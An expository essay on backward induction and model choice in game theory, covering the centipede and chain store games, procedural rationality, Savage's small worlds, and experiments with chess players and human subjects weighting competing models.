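Backward induction requires players to predict what would happen after a move that no rational player should make. The first three turns of the centipede game show why this is difficult. X can stop at the first turn for (1, 0), Y can stop at the second for (0, 2), and X can stop at the third for (3, 1). Suppose the game ends with (2, 4) if X passes at the third turn. X would stop at the third turn, so Y should stop at the second, so X should stop at the first.

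*Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) introduced Aumann's theorem that common knowledge of rationality leads to backward induction. The theorem assumes a strong form of rationality, which covers what a player would do at every decision point, including those that play never reaches.

The economist Ken Binmore objected that this leaves out what players would learn from reaching such a point. If X passes at the first turn, Y has seen X do something that, according to the theory, a rational X would never do. Y might then doubt that X will stop at the third turn. Passing is worth 1 + 3s to Y if X will pass again with probability s, so Y should pass too if s is above one third. But if X can expect this reaction, X should pass at the first turn, let Y pass, and then stop for a payoff of 3, so passing at the first turn would not show that X is irrational.

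Aumann's theorem does not imply that Y would be wrong to think this after a pass, because under its assumptions the pass never happens. In the later note on the centipede game, Aumann also showed that it is enough to assume common knowledge, at the start, only that everyone will choose rationally at the points that play actually reaches. One argument for this starts from the latest turn at which the players think the game could stop. If this is after the first turn, whoever moves just before it knows that passing would let the other player stop next, which is worse for the player now moving than stopping immediately. That player would therefore stop, so the game could not reach the later turn.

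The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proved the opposing theorem, that common knowledge of the strong form of rationality does not imply backward induction. Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, shows that both results are correct because Aumann and Stalnaker interpret "if the player were to reach this point" differently. Stalnaker lets the players revise their beliefs about each other when they reach the point, while Aumann keeps those beliefs fixed.

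In *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, Balkenborg and Winter show that for the induction to work, each player must know that the others will be rational at later decision points, but need not know that they were rational at earlier ones. Y can therefore regard X's first pass as a mistake and still stop at the second turn, provided Y knows that X will not make another. This narrows the dispute to whether Y could still know this after seeing the first mistake.

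Aumann's result also depends on players having knowledge, which cannot be wrong, rather than just certainty. Suppose X is certain that Y will pass, while Y is certain that X will stop at once. Each can still believe that the other is rational. When X passes, Y discovers the error and has to form a new belief. If Y now thinks the probability that X will pass again is above one third, Y passes. X then stops and gets 3.

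Whether Y stops depends on which model Y adopts after an event that its old model ruled out. Backward induction requires a model in which X's mistake was an isolated lapse. This is plausible after one strange move but less so after several. For backward induction to hold, a competitor who has watched a chain store fight seven entrants would have to treat all seven fights as unrelated mistakes. The two-stage game avoids the problem because Y moves last and has nothing left to predict.

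### Modelling the procedure

Simon thought that theorists should study how people decide, and suggested that people often take the first option that meets some level of aspiration. Selten took the same approach in *The Chain Store Paradox*, with a three-level theory of decisions. On the routine level, people do what has worked before. On the level of imagination, they picture how a few scenarios might unfold. On the level of reasoning, they analyse the problem explicitly. The levels can lead to different decisions, and people do not always follow the highest one, because they have learned from experience that long chains of reasoning can go wrong. A store's owner might compare a few imagined futures without assigning them probabilities, and trust a scenario of some early price wars followed by years of peace over the backward induction argument.

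Rubinstein holds that a good model of bounded rationality needs a procedure that "makes sense" and bears some relation to what people do. On this view, a model that takes a fully rational player and has them ignore some aspect of rationality is a bad one. In one of Rubinstein's examples, each voter in an election asks two acquaintances how they will vote. A voter on the left or right switches to the centre candidate only if one acquaintance plans to vote for the centre and the other for the opposite extreme. If 40% of voters favour each extreme and 20% favour the centre, votes settle at about 39% for the centre candidate and 30.5% for each of the others. The least popular candidate therefore wins, even though no voter has calculated the chance of casting a deciding vote.

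*Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1998) applies the same idea to games in general. A newcomer to a large population tries each action once, each time against a randomly chosen opponent, and from then on uses whichever action brought the highest payoff, breaking ties at random. In equilibrium, the share of newcomers who settle on each action equals the share of the population already using it. A player needs to know only which actions are available, and never models the opponents.

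In the small chain store game, this procedure reaches the same result as backward induction. Let s be the share of entrants who stay out and f the share of stores that fight. An entrant settles on staying out only if the store fought its one attempt at entry, so s = f. A store settles on fighting in two cases. In the first, the entrant stayed out when the store tried fighting and came in when it tried accepting, which has probability s(1 − s). In the second, the entrant stayed out both times and the store broke the tie in favour of fighting, which has probability s²/2. Adding these gives f = s − s²/2. Both equations hold only if s and f are zero, so every entrant comes in and every store accepts. Osborne and Rubinstein prove the same result for all games with this structure. The procedure thus rules out the Nash equilibrium in which the threat of a fight keeps entrants out, although no player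 has judged that threat incredible.

In the two-stage game, the procedure gives a different result from backward induction. X tries both moves and Y tries all four plans. In the only equilibrium, X picks 1 about 34% of the time, and Ys use their plans in these proportions:

| Y's plan | Share of Ys |
|---|---|
| Opposite of X | 38% |
| Always 0 | 28% |
| Always 1 | 22% |
| Copy X | 12% |

The average payoffs are about 2.27 for X and 2.30 for Y, while backward induction gives each player 2. Players can therefore earn more than the standard prediction by reasoning less, as well as by making commitments.

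The improvement comes from a mistake in which Y compares two plans against different moves by X. A Y who tries copying against an X who picks 1 gets 3. If it tries the opposite plan against an X who picks 0, it gets 2 and concludes that copying is better. A Y who understood that X moves first could choose the better reply to whichever move X had made.

Osborne and Rubinstein point out the same problem in the centipede game. As the number of turns grows, the probability that the first player stops immediately falls towards zero. They conclude that this apparent resolution of the paradox makes sense only if both players fail to understand the structure of the game. Their second player compares stopping and passing without noticing that neither choice matters unless the first player has passed.

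Players can also try each action many times and compare the totals. As the number of trials grows, any limit of these equilibria is a Nash equilibrium, so the number of trials measures how sophisticated the players are. More sophistication can make everyone worse off. Suppose action A yields 2 and action B yields 1 if the opponent chooses B, and both yield nothing if the opponent chooses A. With one trial of each action, about 59% of players choose A and the average payoff is about 0.66. As the number of trials increases, nearly everyone chooses A and the average payoff approaches zero.

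### Small worlds

Savage's axioms are the usual justification for acting on a single probability model, but Savage did not think they applied to every decision. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage contrasted the proverbs "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". A person who always looked before leaping would list every state of the world and the consequence of every action in each one. Savage thought this was impossible even for someone planning a picnic, and confined the theory to small worlds, where a person can make such a list.

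The two-stage game is a small world if the players play it once, since Y has only four plans. If they play it twice, a complete plan for Y has to cover ten situations, so there are 1,024 plans. With three rounds there are 42 situations and more than four trillion plans. A mathematician can still put a prior on all of them, but X cannot examine each one and judge whether its probability seems right.

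Binmore argues in *Rational Decisions* (2009) that Bayesian methods lose their justification in a large world, where people cannot foresee all the evidence they might receive. In a small world, they can imagine every piece of evidence, consider how they would react to it, and adjust their beliefs until all the reactions are consistent. When they later use Bayes' rule, they are applying judgements they have already made. They cannot do this with evidence they did not foresee, because they have made no judgement about it.

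A player can reserve some probability for "something I have not thought of", but this is hard to use. Suppose X gives 55% to a Y who copies, 40% to a Y who does the opposite and 5% to something else. X picks 0 and Y replies with 1, which rules out copying. The probability of something else is now between 0 and 11%, depending on how likely a 1 was if Y was doing something else, and X has no basis for estimating that. X also knows only that picking 1 in the next round would be worth between 1 and 4 if Y is doing something else.

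Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler make a related argument in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009). They think someone who has no relevant information, and so has to choose a prior arbitrarily, can be more rational in admitting this than in acting as though the prior had a basis. In their view, a rational person needs reasons for their beliefs as well as consistency among their choices, and sometimes has to trade one off against the other. They also find Savage's axioms more convincing when the problem supplies the list of states than when a theorist has to construct one.

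This is the best justification for keeping several models. The earlier objections, including the one that an ideal Bayesian gains nothing from a rule for switching models, assume that the player can list all the possibilities and assign them sensible probabilities. These objections still hold when the player can do both. In a large world, the player has a reason not to average the models, but that reason does not determine which other rule to follow.

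### Price wars in the laboratory

People in experiments may depart from the standard prediction because they compare models, care about the other players, want a reputation or make mistakes. An experiment provides evidence about model comparison only to the extent that it separates these explanations.

In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing* (1994), Yun Joo Jung, John Kagel and Dan Levin had participants play the chain store game. Each store faced eight possible entrants in turn and had a one-in-three chance of being a strong type that earned more by fighting. Weak stores often fought early entrants, then gave way to later ones. Reputation theory predicts this general pattern, because a fight matters most when many competitors are still watching.

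The same pattern could arise if competitors switched models at a threshold instead of averaging them, since both kinds of competitor stay out after enough fights. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to ask competitors for their beliefs after every town and see whether those beliefs changed gradually or jumped.

Telling participants that strong stores do not exist may not remove the effects of reputation either. In a similar lending game, Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt (1988) found that people behaved as though about 17% of borrowers with an incentive to default would repay anyway. They called this belief a "homemade" prior because it came from the participants rather than the experimenters. With Selten's payoffs, believing that a store had a 17% chance of being strong would be enough to deter entry until two towns were left.

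### Chess players in the centipede game

People in laboratory experiments rarely stop the centipede game at the first turn. In Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey's 1992 experiments, players did so in 7% of four-turn games and about 1% of six-turn games.

In *Field Centipedes* (2009), Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij had highly ranked chess players, who practise backward induction, play a six-turn centipede game. 69% stopped immediately, including all the grandmasters. In a separate laboratory experiment, students stopped immediately in 3% of games against other students, but in 30% against chess players.

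The students had not become better at induction between these games, so the difference must come from what they expected of their opponents. In this version, the first player gets 4 by stopping at the first turn. If she passes, she gets 2 if the opponent then stops, or 16 if the opponent passes and she stops at the third turn. She should therefore pass if the probability that the opponent will pass is above one in seven. This condition holds against most students, so a student who passes may be maximising her expected payoff with an accurate model of the opponent.

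Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff found the opposite in *Checkmate* (2011). Only 3.9% of their chess players stopped at the first turn, and none of the 16 grandmasters did. The same people played a race to 100, in which two players take turns adding a number to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. If each can add between 1 and 9, a player who reaches 90 can always win, because the opponent must leave a total between 91 and 99. The same argument applies to every lower multiple of ten. A player who works this out can win from any of these totals, whatever the opponent believes or wants.

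Many of the chess players used backward induction in the race, but their success there was not systematically related to their choices in the centipede game. Passing is therefore poor evidence that someone cannot do backward induction. It may instead reflect expectations about the opponent or a preference for larger total payoffs.

It is still hard to explain why the results from the two groups of grandmasters differed. The groups had similar skills, so a difference in computing ability is probably not the reason. They may have expected different things of their opponents or understood the task differently, but their moves alone are not enough to tell which. Neither experiment supports the idea that players fixed a copying rule in advance, since they had no way to commit to one.

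### People with two models in front of them

The experiments most directly relevant to comparing models have no opponent. In *Weighting Competing Models*, Aina and Schneider (2026) gave 300 Americans seven problems about two bags, A and B, each holding six purple or orange balls. Two "robots" proposed different contents for the bags, and a fair random draw decided which robot's proposal was true. The computer then picked a bag at random and showed participants one ball from it, and they had to state the probability that the ball came from bag A. Each robot displayed the answer that would be correct if its own proposal were true, so participants only had to decide how much weight to give each robot.

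In one problem, the first robot put one purple ball in bag A and three in bag B, while the second put five in bag A and one in bag B. A purple ball has a probability of one third under the first proposal and one half under the second, so it favours the second robot. An orange ball favours the first. The possible ways of using the models lead to these answers, shown beside the share of all guesses in the seven problems that came within two percentage points of each rule's prediction:

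| Rule | Answer after purple | Answer after orange | Share of guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the better-fitting model | 83% | 63% | 33% |
| Average the two answers equally | 54% | 40% | 18% |
| Use only the worse-fitting model | 25% | 17% | 12% |
| Weight the models by Bayes' rule | 60% | 43% | 8% |

The most common approach was to choose the better-fitting model and ignore the other. Aina and Schneider attribute most choices of the worse-fitting model to mistakes in judging the fit. More than 40% of participants used the same rule in all seven problems, so their answers were not just random errors. The average guess was only about five percentage points from the Bayesian answer, so anyone who looked only at averages would have missed all this.

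In the example, a person who chooses the better-fitting model raises the probability of bag A from 50% to 83% after seeing a purple ball and to 63% after seeing an orange one. They therefore know before seeing the ball that they will become more confident in bag A, which no Bayesian could expect. Among participants who saw both colours in the same problem, the two answers moved in the same direction in half of the pairs.

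Aina and Schneider's participants did compare models by how well they fit the data, and they dropped the worse-fitting one on very weak evidence. A purple ball favours the second robot by a Bayes factor of only 1.5, far below the threshold of 20 in the earlier example of Ba's rule. But the participants had no model to begin with, whereas Ba's player starts out committed to one theory and needs a reason to leave it.

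Participants still preferred the better-fitting model when they had to take an extra step to see the robots' answers, and when a third robot offered the correct Bayesian answer. This preference may nevertheless reflect limited computation. Aina and Schneider cite a 2025 experiment by Musolff and Zimmermann in which people relied more on a single model as the calculations became more complex. They also cite an experiment by Kendall and Charles in which participants saw competing causal explanations and tended to average them, so people do not always select a single model.

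Outside the laboratory, people usually have to find the models themselves. In *Extracting Models From Data Sets*, Fréchette, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) gave participants data on several variables and almost no information about how the data were produced. Participants identified the correct pattern of correlations 61% of the time. They got it wrong 13% of the time, most often when there was a confounding variable, which influences the others and can create a misleading correlation between them.

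Both experiments concern models of chance. Participants could not choose a model for its higher payoff, and no opponent could respond to their choice, so the results do not test Gagen's claim about players who choose among descriptions of their own moves. The two-stage game could test that claim if Y fixed a rule by computer before X moved, and X could see the rule in some games but not in others. Gagen predicts that Y will copy and X will pick 1 in both cases. Commitment theory predicts this only when X can see the rule, and only if Y's options exclude the partly random rule that would pay Y more. Some Ys might still copy out of generosity when X cannot see the rule. An experimenter could measure this generosity by having the same people reply to a computer that always picks 1 and passes its winnings to another participant.
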